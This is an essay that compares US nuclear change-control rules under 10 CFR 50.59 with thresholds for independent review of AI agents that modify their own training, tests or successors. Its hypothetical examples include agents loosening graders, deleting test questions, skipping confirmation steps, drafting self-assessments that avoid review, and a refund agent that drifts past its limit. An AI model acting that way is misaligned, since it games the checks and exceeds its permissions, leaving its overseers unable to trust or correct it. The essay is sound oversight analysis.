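# Change-control thresholds for AI systems that modify their own training or successors

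## What a change-control threshold decides, and which AI modifications it would cover

Organisations that run hazardous or safety-critical systems change them constantly, for example by replacing a pump, rewriting a procedure or patching software. An independent reviewer has time to examine only a few of these changes before they take effect, so the organisation needs a rule for choosing them, called a change-control threshold. The threshold determines whether the operator may make a change on its own judgement or needs prior review. In prior review, someone independent of the people proposing the change, such as a regulator or a separate body inside the company, must examine and approve it before it takes effect. US nuclear plants have worked under such a rule for decades. AI developers now face a similar problem because AI systems write a growing share of the code, data and experiments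 used to produce the next AI system.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an idea of how much code there is to review. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but the count is still a fair measure of the reviewing work because a reviewer has to read every line. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude generates it.

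*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. According to the paper, automation could narrow or widen this gap. Agents leave kinds of logs that human researchers do not, and AI tools can do some of the checking. But automated researchers also produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour, and people who have stopped writing code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors in it.

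Anthropic's human reviewers already see only a small share of the agent activity that its monitors flag. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's own data, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer. Those reviewers look at work that agents have already finished. Prior review not only takes reviewers' time but also holds up the work until they are done.

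### Three outcomes

Suppose an agent at an AI developer proposes three changes. The first would correct the labels on a chart in an internal dashboard. This change is dropped from consideration at screening, a quick first check, because a chart label could not meet any criterion for prior review. It needs no more than a one-line note.

The agent also proposes to rewrite the program that feeds data to a model during training, so that it runs faster while delivering the same data in the same order. Because this change affects training, it cannot be dismissed at screening. The developer writes a self-assessment explaining what the change does, why it meets none of the criteria, and which test showed that the data was identical. The developer files the self-assessment where an inspector can find it, and the work proceeds without anyone's permission.

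Finally, the agent plans to replace the grader that scores the model's answers during training. If the developer's rule covers changes to the training signal, work stops until an independent reviewer approves the change.

These outcomes determine who must check a change and when, without classifying it as safe, probably safe or dangerous. The new grader may be better than the old one, but it needs prior review because the earlier approval rested on the old grader and nobody independent has examined the new one. The faster data program may contain a bug that ruins a training run, but the threshold makes the developer, not the reviewer, responsible for finding it. Judging the safety of every change would require a full analysis of each one, and the threshold exists to ration that work.

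If a threshold sends too many changes to review, the queue grows, reviewers start to skim, and harmless improvements wait longer. If it sends too few, a harmful change can go through with approval only from the people who wanted it.

Automated review does not remove the choice. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it merges. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the tool would still have missed about two thirds of them. It is also doubtful that a Claude model checking code written by another Claude model is independent enough for prior review. Such a tool is better suited to helping with screening and self-assessment.

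### What automated development can modify

An AI model is the product of several things that an agent can alter, and a threshold has to say which of them it covers. The main ones, each with an invented example:

- Training data: an agent writes 10,000 worked programming problems, and the developer adds them to the next model's training set.
- The reward or grading signal, which tells the training process which outputs to reinforce: an agent loosens a grader so that it accepts answers in any format, and the grader begins to accept some wrong answers too.
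- Training code and hyperparameters (settings, such as the size of each learning step, that stay outside what the model learns): an agent doubles the learning rate to finish a run sooner.
- Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training: an agent puts a model through a short extra round of training on customer complaints and swaps in the result.
- Scaffold and memory, meaning the prompts, tools, stored notes and surrounding code that turn a model into an agent: an agent writes itself a note to skip a slow confirmation step.
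- The tests: an agent deletes an evaluation question that it judges faulty.
- The design of a successor: an agent proposes a different internal architecture for the next model and a new order for its stages of training.

Agents already do some of this very well. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The correctness checks are the only reason to believe that the faster code still does the same thing, and tests like these are among the things an agent might change.

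The division into seven kinds is coarse. Anthropic sorted its own model-development work into 378 categories at the finest level, too many to write a sensible criterion for each. The seven kinds also overlap in practice. If a developer uses the same grader to train a model and to evaluate the finished product, a single edit to the grader changes both the reward and the tests.

Gaps in coverage matter because work moves to where controls are lighter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example. On 7 August, the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, Astra-class models' share of computing power in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Use by other classes of model rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the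 drop. OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for the chips, which is ordinary and blameless. A threshold that covered changes to weights but not to scaffolds would probably have a similar effect, shifting more of the improvement to scaffolds.

### Editing itself and building a successor

The phrase "self-improvement" runs together two activities that call for different controls.

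A deployed agent that edits its own memory, scaffold or weights changes a system that people are already using. The edit takes effect immediately, perhaps in the middle of a task, and no routine step prompts anyone to review it. The agent's approval is then based on evidence about a slightly different system. To require review before such edits, a developer has to remove the agent's permission to write to those files and make it submit change requests instead.

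Helping to build a successor is slower and more diffuse. A successor is a later model whose training data, code, reward or design came partly from an earlier model. The earlier model doesn't change, and its contributions sit in a codebase or dataset until a training run uses them. Reviewers can therefore step in before the run starts, before staff begin to use the new model, and before release. Tracing the new model's behavior to a particular contribution is harder, because thousands of small ones may go into one run. If the model behaves oddly, its developer may never find the edit responsible, or no single edit may be responsible.

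Most of what the companies publish concerns successors. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which it says it has not yet achieved. Some companies use the term for any use of AI feedback to improve models, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A rule based on the term would therefore cover every large developer or none of them, depending on whose definition it adopted. A rule that names kinds of modification avoids this dispute over definitions.

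### How much of the work AI did by late 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Work counts as led by Claude at AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the measured work reached AL5, but more than 90% was at the level of "collaboration" or higher.

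According to IT之家, Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rater assigned the levels. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, which is reason to treat 26% as a rough figure. The rise since February is harder to explain by rater bias, because that bias would have to have grown enormously in six months.

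OpenAI's November follow-up under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), measured success instead of autonomy. It estimates that in October agents completed unaided 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents did well at monitoring but failed 75% of the time at complex inference coding, which is writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. This weakness matters for a threshold because the changes it sorts come from building work, and inference coding is an important kind of building. Longer tasks often still needed human help. OpenAI had found in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, even though agents were by then working 3.1 eight-hour days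 for every day of human labour.

The 26% and the 46% measure different things, and the share of changes that took effect without anyone reading them would be more useful than either for designing thresholds. An engineer may read every line of a task that Claude led, or approve a collaborative one without reading it closely. Chan and colleagues propose measures that come closer, including how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, which permissions AI systems hold, and how many defects earlier reviews missed. The number of missed defects would be the best indicator of these for whether review works, but they judge that it takes the most effort to collect.

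Staff of METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their central estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration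 over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some acceleration looks well supported, but the factor of two is much less so. Even a modest speed-up matters for change control, because it brings more changes per month and, as Chan and colleagues argue, raises the stakes of single decisions, such as whether to train the next model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

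Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects to the term "self-improvement" and to the inference behind it. Much of the measured progress is on problems whose answers a program can check, and developers now train models by rewarding such answers. Gains on these problems may not carry over to the judgement that research requires. An improvement loop also needs a signal that shows which changes are improvements, and something has to produce that signal and revise it when it goes wrong. If people do that, it is unclear what the "self" refers to. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished human papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

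The objection describes 2026 well, and the companies' own accounts support it. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In Anthropic's most striking demonstration, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

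It is less certain how long the description will hold. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour and asked various models for a better next step. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. The sample consists of human mistakes and another Claude judged the results, so the percentages themselves are weak evidence, but their increase counts against Salvaggio.

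Change control can use the point about signals without settling what the "self" is. People use the reward and the tests to define what counts as an improvement and to judge every other change. An agent that edits either one therefore alters the standard by which its developer will judge the rest of its work. This is a stronger reason to review such edits in advance than any figure for how much of the research AI now leads.

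## How US nuclear plants decide which changes need approval

A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, sets eight criteria for when a US nuclear plant may change its equipment or procedures, or run a test, without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licensee (the company that holds the operating licence) applies the criteria itself. Under one of them, the plant needs approval before it changes certain methods of judging its own safety.

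The licensee compares each change with the plant's final safety analysis report. The report describes the equipment and how staff operate it, lists the accidents the designers planned for, and contains the calculations showing that the plant would cope with them. The NRC relied on this report when it licensed the plant, so a change that leaves the report's conclusions intact does not need NRC review first. The NRC and the industry disagreed for much of the 1990s about what the rule's wording meant.

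### The "unreviewed safety question"

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued the rule in 1962 and revised some of its criteria in 1968. In the version that stood until 1999, a licensee needed prior approval to change the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. It also needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that replaced this test, reproduces its three parts. A change involved an unreviewed safety question if:

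- the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction already covered in the safety analysis "may be increased";
- the change might make possible an accident or malfunction of a type that the analysis did not cover;
- the change reduced the "margin of safety" behind any technical specification.

Much of the trouble came from the word "may", because almost any work on a plant may increase some probability, and an engineer can rarely prove that it has not. The test's name, "unreviewed safety question", was also misleading. It sounds like a finding that something is unsafe, but the test only determined whether the licensee needed prior approval. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, described the rule as a threshold for prior approval "rather than a safety or acceptability test".

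### Millstone

In 1995, Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, was found to have been refuelling in a way that fell outside its design basis. Its refuelling practices did not match the analysis and assumptions in its safety report. The discovery raised questions about the whole system that lets licensees approve their own changes. The NRC's chairman took up these questions in two memoranda that autumn, and the staff began reviewing the rule.

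Better criteria alone would not have prevented a case like this, because a licensee applies them only when somebody proposes a change, and a plant's practice can drift away from its safety report without a proposal. The NRC calls the result a "de facto change". Under the staff approach that Thompson set out, a licensee that finds degraded equipment and repairs it promptly needs no evaluation under the rule. If the licensee passes up the first reasonable opportunity for repair, such as a long enough outage, the staff would regard the delay as a decision to change the plant, and the licensee would have to evaluate it like any other change. If the change turned out to need approval, a running plant could normally keep running, provided the necessary equipment worked and the licensee applied within days. Once shut down, the plant could not restart until the licensee had made the repair or received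 approval.

The review also found that the safety reports were incomplete. Licensees had not added every new analysis to their reports, and the NRC had not made them do so. After being licensed, a plant might have installed equipment to meet a new safety requirement without describing that equipment in its report. The rule covered only what the report described, so later changes to the equipment could fall outside the rule.

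### How the staff and the industry read the rule

Many licensees used NSAC-125, a 1989 industry handbook that explained how to carry out the evaluations. In August 1996 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, issued a slightly revised draft called NEI 96-07. According to Thompson, the NRC's staff thought the handbook's process was generally sound, and inspections showed that evaluations had improved since licensees began using it. But the staff would not endorse it, because on some points it was more lenient than the rule.

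The most important disagreement was over how to treat uncertainty. Under the industry guidance, the licensee did not have to count a change in probability as an increase if it was so small or uncertain that nobody could reasonably conclude it had occurred. The staff held that if the licensee was uncertain whether a probability had gone up, then it "may" have gone up, and the change needed approval.

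They also disagreed about consequences, meaning the radiation dose people would receive in an accident. The industry guidance sometimes let a licensee proceed without approval even if the new dose exceeded the figure in the safety report. The staff held that any dose above that figure required approval, and Thompson warned that licensees who followed the guidance on this point could face enforcement action.

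The staff's reading of the text was better, but the staff conceded that it did not account for how much a change affected risk, and that the approval process could be burdensome for changes with "little true safety significance". A single word was worth arguing over because a change below the threshold could go ahead at once, while one just above it had to wait for a licence amendment. The licensee might not have to report a change below the threshold for up to two years.

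Thompson reported problems with only a small subset of the situations that licensees evaluated, after more than thirty years of experience, so the rule as a whole had not failed. This is a regulator's view of its own system and deserves some caution, but Thompson was arguing for changes and had no obvious reason to play the problems down.

### Why "may be increased" became "more than a minimal increase"

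The NRC proposed a new rule in October 1998 and received comments from 60 organisations and individuals, including 35 utilities. A few thought the rewrite unnecessary and wanted the agency to endorse the industry's guidelines instead. The final version, published in October 1999, dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" because it confused the need for approval with a judgement about safety. The NRC replaced it with a list of the conditions under which a licensee must apply for a licence amendment.

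It also replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". The NRC wrote that strict interpretation of the old words had placed a significant burden on the industry "with no clear safety benefits". It argued that a tiny increase in probability could not have altered its original licensing decisions, because the reviewers had not relied on precise probabilities. They had sorted accidents into rough classes: likely to happen more than once, likely to happen once in the plant's life, and unlikely to happen during its life. For equipment, they had generally assumed that a part would fail and checked that the plant could cope, without estimating how often it would fail. The NRC also argued that the dose limits were conservative enough to absorb a small increase.

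Some commenters found "minimal" too vague and asked for a number. The NRC kept the standard qualitative but gave guidance on where it starts and stops:

- An effect too small or uncertain to count as a real change is not an increase. This is the industry's wording, which the NRC now accepted, and the commenters pointed out that the new rule allowed somewhat more than that.
- A change that moves an accident into a more frequent class is more than minimal. Staying within the class is not enough to show that an increase is minimal, since the classes are wide.
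- A change that pushes the stress on piping above the values allowed in the engineering code is more than minimal. So is one that breaks a specific commitment to have duplicate, varied or physically separate equipment.
- A dose that stays within what the existing analysis already assumed is no increase at all. For larger doses, most commenters favoured counting an increase as minimal up to 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory guideline.

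The licensee must still meet every regulatory limit, however small the increase. The NRC also wanted a "minimal" increase to stay well below a "significant increase". Under another regulation, if an amendment involves a "significant increase", any hearing on it must finish before the NRC can grant the amendment.

The word "minimal" in the new rule is hardly more precise than "may" in the old one. The rewrite had a larger effect on who decides doubtful cases. As NRC staff read the old rule, licensees had to send these cases to the NRC. Under the new rule, an increase in accident frequency counts as more than minimal only if it is discernible and attributable to the change, so licensees decide most doubtful cases themselves. This default is reasonable for a plant whose equipment engineers understand well, but it would be much riskier for a system whose behaviour they cannot predict.

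### The procedure today

The government publishes the current text of the regulation online in the eCFR as *Changes, tests, and experiments*. In practice, a licensee works through it in stages.

The licensee first determines whether the rule applies. Some kinds of change, such as those to emergency plans or quality assurance, have more specific procedures in other regulations, and the licensee follows those instead. If a change requires amending the technical specifications, the licensee needs NRC approval regardless of the eight criteria.

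Plants next screen out anything that doesn't meet the rule's definition of a "change". The rule defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will be accomplished. The NRC added this definition in 1999 after commenters complained that even trivial additions would otherwise need a full evaluation. Screening excludes new job titles, for example, and replacement parts equivalent to the old ones.

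The licensee has to check whether a new part affects equipment described in the safety report, even if the report doesn't mention the part itself. For example, the report may describe a pump but not its bearings, and new bearings could affect how the pump performs. Taking a component out of service for maintenance is not in itself a change, but leaving it out for a long time has the same effect as removing it from the plant, and the NRC saw no way to distinguish the two.

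If screening does not exempt a change from evaluation, the licensee checks it against the eight criteria. If the change meets any of them, the licensee must obtain a licence amendment before implementing it. If it meets none, the licensee writes down why and goes ahead.

The licensee assesses its own changes in a written evaluation, which the rule requires it to retain. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changed procedures and of tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it also sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises the evaluation of it.

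Some licensees asked whether they could install a modification while waiting for permission to use it. The NRC agreed, as long as the installation and testing did not themselves require approval. If the NRC later refuses permission, the licensee has to alter the modification or do without its benefits. Large engineering changes can take months or years, so installing them early saves a lot of time. An AI developer could similarly separate training a model from deploying it, though less cleanly, because people have to run a model to test it.

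### The eight criteria

The criteria fall into three groups. In the eCFR's text, the first six criteria refer to accidents or malfunctions "previously evaluated" in the safety report, and the last two refer to limits and methods described there. In plain words, a licensee needs approval if the change would do any of the following:

| Group | Approval is necessary if the change would |
|---|---|
| Increases in a known risk | 1. make a known accident more than minimally more frequent |
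| | 2. make a known malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely |
| | 3. make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse |
| | 4. make the consequences of a known malfunction more than minimally worse |
| New kinds of failure | 5. make possible an accident of a type that the report does not cover |
| | 6. make possible a malfunction of important equipment with a result that the report does not cover |
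| Limits or methods altered | 7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material |
| | 8. depart from a method of analysis that the report uses to establish the design or show that it is safe |

"Consequences" here means radiation dose, which the NRC counts for control room operators as well as people outside the plant. The barriers in the seventh criterion are the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed system that carries the coolant, and the containment building.

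The last four criteria make no allowance for minimal effects. A new type of accident triggers review even if it is less likely than the known ones, because the NRC has never considered it and so cannot have judged it acceptable. The seventh criterion also applies when a licensee changes the limit but not its equipment.

The eighth criterion exempts altered methods whose results are conservative or essentially the same, and methods that the NRC has already approved for the intended use. The NRC reasoned that, without control over methods, a licensee could adopt a more favourable calculation and then use it to show that a later change needed no approval.

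### Replacing a valve

In its discussion, the NRC mentions a plant that replaces a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one. If the new valve meets certain requirements, the agency considers any increase in the likelihood of malfunction to be minimal at most. The discussion doesn't include the rest of the evaluation, but imagining it shows how each criterion covers a different part of the review.

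Suppose the valve is on an emergency cooling line. It stays shut during normal operation and must open after an accident to let water reach the reactor core. The technical specifications do not depend on the type of valve, and no other regulation covers the swap. Compressed air, rather than an electric motor, will now open the valve, which affects how the plant performs a safety function. The licensee therefore has to evaluate the change and cannot screen it out.

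The valve responds to accidents rather than causing them, so replacing it makes no known accident more frequent. The likelihood of a malfunction is harder to assess, because the plant has two cooling lines in case one fails and the NRC requires the replacement to preserve the redundant "motive force". Here each valve has its own air supply. If both drew air from one compressor, a single breakdown could disable both lines, and the licensee would need approval.

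The engineers check the valve's opening time to see whether the change could worsen the consequences of an accident. The old valve opened in 15 seconds, the new one takes 25, and the safety analysis assumed 30. The calculated dose does not go up, because the analysis already assumed a slower valve than the new one. If the new valve took 35 seconds, the licensee would have to recalculate the dose. The consequences of a malfunction are also unchanged, because the analysis assumed that one valve might stick shut and showed that the other line could supply enough water.

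The question of new failures is harder. A motor-operated valve usually stays where it is when it loses power, but an air-operated valve that loses air is usually pushed to a set position by a spring. If the spring closes the valve, no water flows from that line, which the analysis already covers. If the spring opens it, water might flow when the analysis assumed none would, with results that nobody has examined. The swap would then require approval even if the air supply were extremely reliable. The licensee chooses a valve that closes, and finds no way for the swap to cause a new type of accident.

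Finally, the engineers check limits and methods. The temperatures and pressures in the accident calculations stay the same, so the swap doesn't exceed or alter any limit on the barriers. The engineers used the calculation method already in the safety report. If the valve had passed only because they switched to a new, less cautious computer model, that switch could have required approval on its own.

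The change meets none of the criteria, so the licensee files its evaluation, installs the valve without NRC approval, and includes a summary in its next report. The agency can later inspect the evaluation and dispute any step, but only because the steps are written down.

A change meant to improve safety goes through the same process, even when the NRC prompted it. The NRC gives the example of its station blackout rule, which requires plants to be able to cope with losing both normal and emergency alternating-current power. One way to comply is to connect an extra diesel generator to the circuits that feed safety equipment. But if the generator is not built to safety standards, connecting it could make those circuits more likely to fail. The licensee must therefore evaluate the change before making it, and may need NRC approval.

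### The July 2026 proposal

The criteria may soon become looser. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a broad package of proposed changes to reactor regulation, with 45 days for comment. The package responds to Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, in which President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, includes two changes to 50.59.

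One proposal would let licensees use probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase is minimal. In such an assessment, engineers model the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how often each would happen. The two most important results are core damage frequency, the estimated rate at which the reactor core would suffer damage, and large early release frequency, the estimated rate at which a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could take protective action. A licensee could proceed if the change had a small enough effect on these figures and preserved safety margins and layered protection.

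This option would apply only to the first two criteria, on the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. To use it, licensees would need a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has found acceptable in an earlier application. They could continue to use engineering judgement if they preferred.

The NRC rejected a similar suggestion in 1999. Commenters wanted to borrow numerical guidelines written for changes that NRC staff would review, but licensees would have applied them to changes that nobody reviewed in advance. The guidelines also dealt with total risk, including severe accidents, whereas 50.59 deals with the specific accidents that the plant was designed to withstand. The NRC now argues that risk models have matured and that it has used them successfully in many other regulations. It says they would supplement the existing safety analysis, not replace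 it. Prior acceptance of the model partly answers the objection about advance review, but the NRC would still not check each calculation before the licensee acted on it. A number is easier to audit than a judgement that something is "minimal", but its reliability depends on how complete the model's list of failures is.

The other proposal would let a licensee change some analysis methods without approval under an NRC-approved programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification is checking that the software solves its equations correctly, validation is comparing its predictions with real measurements, and uncertainty quantification is estimating how far wrong the predictions could be. The NRC's approval would have to cover the particular method, and the new version would have to meet the programme's credibility criteria. The NRC rejects a single generic programme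 because the physics and the sources of error differ too much between reactors.

The argument for the proposal is that the present rule discourages improvement. Many plants still rely on methods from their original safety reports. Newer software would often be more realistic, but a licensee that wants to switch may need a licence amendment. Designers of new kinds of reactor also start with little operating data and would like to update their methods as data comes in. Under the proposal, the NRC would review the process for accepting methods instead of each new method. However, this would weaken the strictest part of the 1999 rule, where the agency meant to allow only a little flexibility when a new method gave less cautious results.

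The NRC appears not to have finalised the proposal by early December 2026. In September, Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, quoted the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as expecting some final rules around the end of the year and others deeper into 2027. The NRC finalised a different rule under the executive order on 22 October. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), that rule lets applicants for commercial reactors use test data from government demonstration programmes, and it was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. A separate proposal from September would reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping, among other changes, according to gHale (2026) in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, but that summary does not list 50.59.

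The overhaul has also raised doubts about the NRC's independence. Murphy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, considers the agency's political independence compromised, partly because it must now get White House approval for changes to its regulations. Nieh rejected this, saying the NRC still makes its own regulatory decisions. The dispute matters for any threshold because requiring prior review of a change achieves little if the reviewer is not free to refuse it.

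### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The rule depends on the safety report, because all eight criteria compare a change with something in it. An AI developer can test a finished model, but it has no equivalent document that lists the model's components, what each one does, and the calculated effects if that component fails. Nobody can trace how 10,000 new training problems affect a model's behaviour the way an engineer can trace how new bearings affect a pump and how the pump affects core cooling. Screening would be the first step to become less reliable, since it requires knowing which parts affect which functions.

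Nuclear engineers also have a settled list of accident types, such as a broken coolant pipe, so they can check whether a change makes a new type possible. AI developers are still discovering how their systems fail. If a developer listed very specific failures, almost every modification would introduce a new one and need review. Broad headings such as "misuse" and "loss of control" would cover nearly any failure, so the criterion would almost never apply.

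The 1999 rule's treatment of uncertainty would also cause problems for AI, because a licensee does not have to count an increase in risk that it cannot discern. The effects of a new grader or new training data may be impossible to discern until the model has been trained. A developer that borrowed the phrase "more than a minimal increase" could honestly find no such increase in most of its changes because it did not know what they would do. The staff's old reading, under which uncertainty was itself a reason for review, would suit AI better in principle, but it would send more changes to review than reviewers could handle.

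Nuclear plants change slowly enough that a report every two years lets an inspector find a bad evaluation while it still matters. AI development moves much faster, so a report on the same schedule would describe models that the developer had long since replaced, and any error in an early change could already have passed into several successors.

A new valve plays no part in its own evaluation, but an AI agent may propose a change, write the code for it and draft the self-assessment explaining why nobody needs to review it. The nuclear rule requires written evaluations and allows inspections on the assumption that licensees have commercial reasons to avoid review, but it was not designed for equipment that helps evaluate itself.

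These objections are weaker against the criteria on limits and methods than against the others. To apply those criteria, a reviewer only has to check whether someone has altered a limit or test that an earlier approval relied on, which is usually visible in the change itself. The reviewer does not need to predict how a model will behave or have a complete list of accidents, but the developer needs to have recorded which limits and tests the approval relied on.

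## Writing down the baseline and protecting the tests

When the NRC relaxed its change rule, 50.59, in 1999, it left out gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium, because too little was known about their design. These plants worked under a rule very similar to the old 50.59. A commenter argued that they should have the same new flexibility, because how an operator evaluates changes should not depend on how detailed the plant's description is. The NRC replied that these plants had far less design information than reactors, and that change control can succeed only if people understand the design basis of the equipment they are changing.

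AI developers resemble the diffusion plants more than the reactors. Before they can sort changes, they need a baseline, which is the documented state of the approved system and the analysis that supported its approval.

### What a baseline has to contain

A reactor's baseline is its safety analysis report. The eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* requires the report to include design bases, operating limits and the safety analysis, so an engineer can look up what a part is for, which limits apply to it, and which calculation showed that the plant would stay within them.

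No single AI document does all of this, but four kinds each do some of it:

- A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, reports how the finished model did on tests of ability and safety. It usually describes the training data in broad categories and seldom identifies the graders or the versions of the training code.
- A safety case argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It comes closest to the nuclear report because it ties a conclusion to its grounds. Those grounds are mostly test results and safeguards, though, and not an account of how the model's parts produce its behaviour.
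- A risk report estimates the danger from a company's models at a given date. It is usually too general to show whether a new grader would alter the estimate.
- A training specification, which stays inside the company, lists the data, code, settings and rewards for a training run. It is the most exact description of what the developer built, but it doesn't explain why the result was acceptable.

A developer with all four would often still lack the links between them. Suppose a system card reports that a model complied with 2% of harmful requests in testing, and another document describes a filter that blocks some requests before they reach the model. Unless somebody recorded whether the filter was running during the test, a reviewer can't tell whether changing the filter makes the 2% figure out of date.

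Developers could record these links without publishing them. For a grader that checks programming answers, a useful entry would include a digital fingerprint of the exact file and the grader's purpose, to reward only programs that produce the right output. It would also list the grader's limits, such as ten seconds of running time and no network access, and the approvals that relied on it. Anyone proposing to edit the file would then know which approvals the edit could affect.

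The EU's AI Act also depends on a baseline, since it requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, reconstructs that baseline as the system's intended purpose plus a "trustworthiness profile", the set of requirements, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, that define when it is working properly. Ferrario recommends that providers state the intended purpose precisely enough to test and report trustworthiness in a standard form. He also finds that the Act has no auditable test for whether two versions in use at the same time count as the same system. This problem is severe for a developer that runs thousands of copies of an agent, because the copies may have different tools and memories, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

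### Defining a change by what it affects

The 1999 rule covers a pump's bearings because it defines a change by its effect on a function. AI systems also have many minor parts that affect a function. Suppose an agent cuts the time limit in the grader above from ten seconds to five to save computing power. The grading logic stays the same, and a less careful baseline might have omitted the time limit. But correct programs that need seven seconds now fail. Training will penalise them, and the next model will learn to avoid slow solutions even where they are the only correct ones.

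The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Changing the time limit means editing a single number, but it could matter a great deal. An agent could also reformat 5,000 lines of training code without changing what the code does, and comparing the outputs before and after would confirm this.

This definition works best for components that people designed for a purpose, such as graders, data filters, monitors and permission systems. It works badly for training data because nobody can trace the data's effects in advance. A developer therefore cannot honestly screen most new training data out of review, and that data should at least get a written self-assessment.

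### Changes that nobody proposed

A de facto change arises without a proposal, so somebody has to discover it before anyone can evaluate it. In one of the NRC's examples, a plant's report states that its auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators after certain accidents, deliver 700 gallons a minute. A test shows that they now deliver only 500. The licensee repeats the safety analysis by the same method, finds that 500 is enough to stay within every safety limit, and decides to keep the pumps and correct the report.

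The pumps have already weakened, so nobody can approve that change in advance. The NRC therefore treats the correction to the report as the proposed change. The licensee must evaluate the correction and, if it meets any of the criteria, get approval before closing the issue. In the pump example, the licensee needs only the evaluation.

The licensee learned about the pumps from a test, and an AI developer would often have to learn about drift the same way. For example, a customer service agent might be allowed to pay refunds but have to ask a person before paying more than $100. It keeps notes on past cases, and over three months they fill up with examples of staff approving larger refunds. The agent then begins to pay larger refunds without asking, even though its weights, prompt and permissions are still exactly what the developer approved.

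Comparing the agent's files with their recorded fingerprints would reveal the new notes, but an agent with a memory is supposed to write notes, so their presence alone is little evidence of a problem. The developer would have to rerun the approval tests with the agent's current memory loaded, because tests on a fresh copy would miss the problem.

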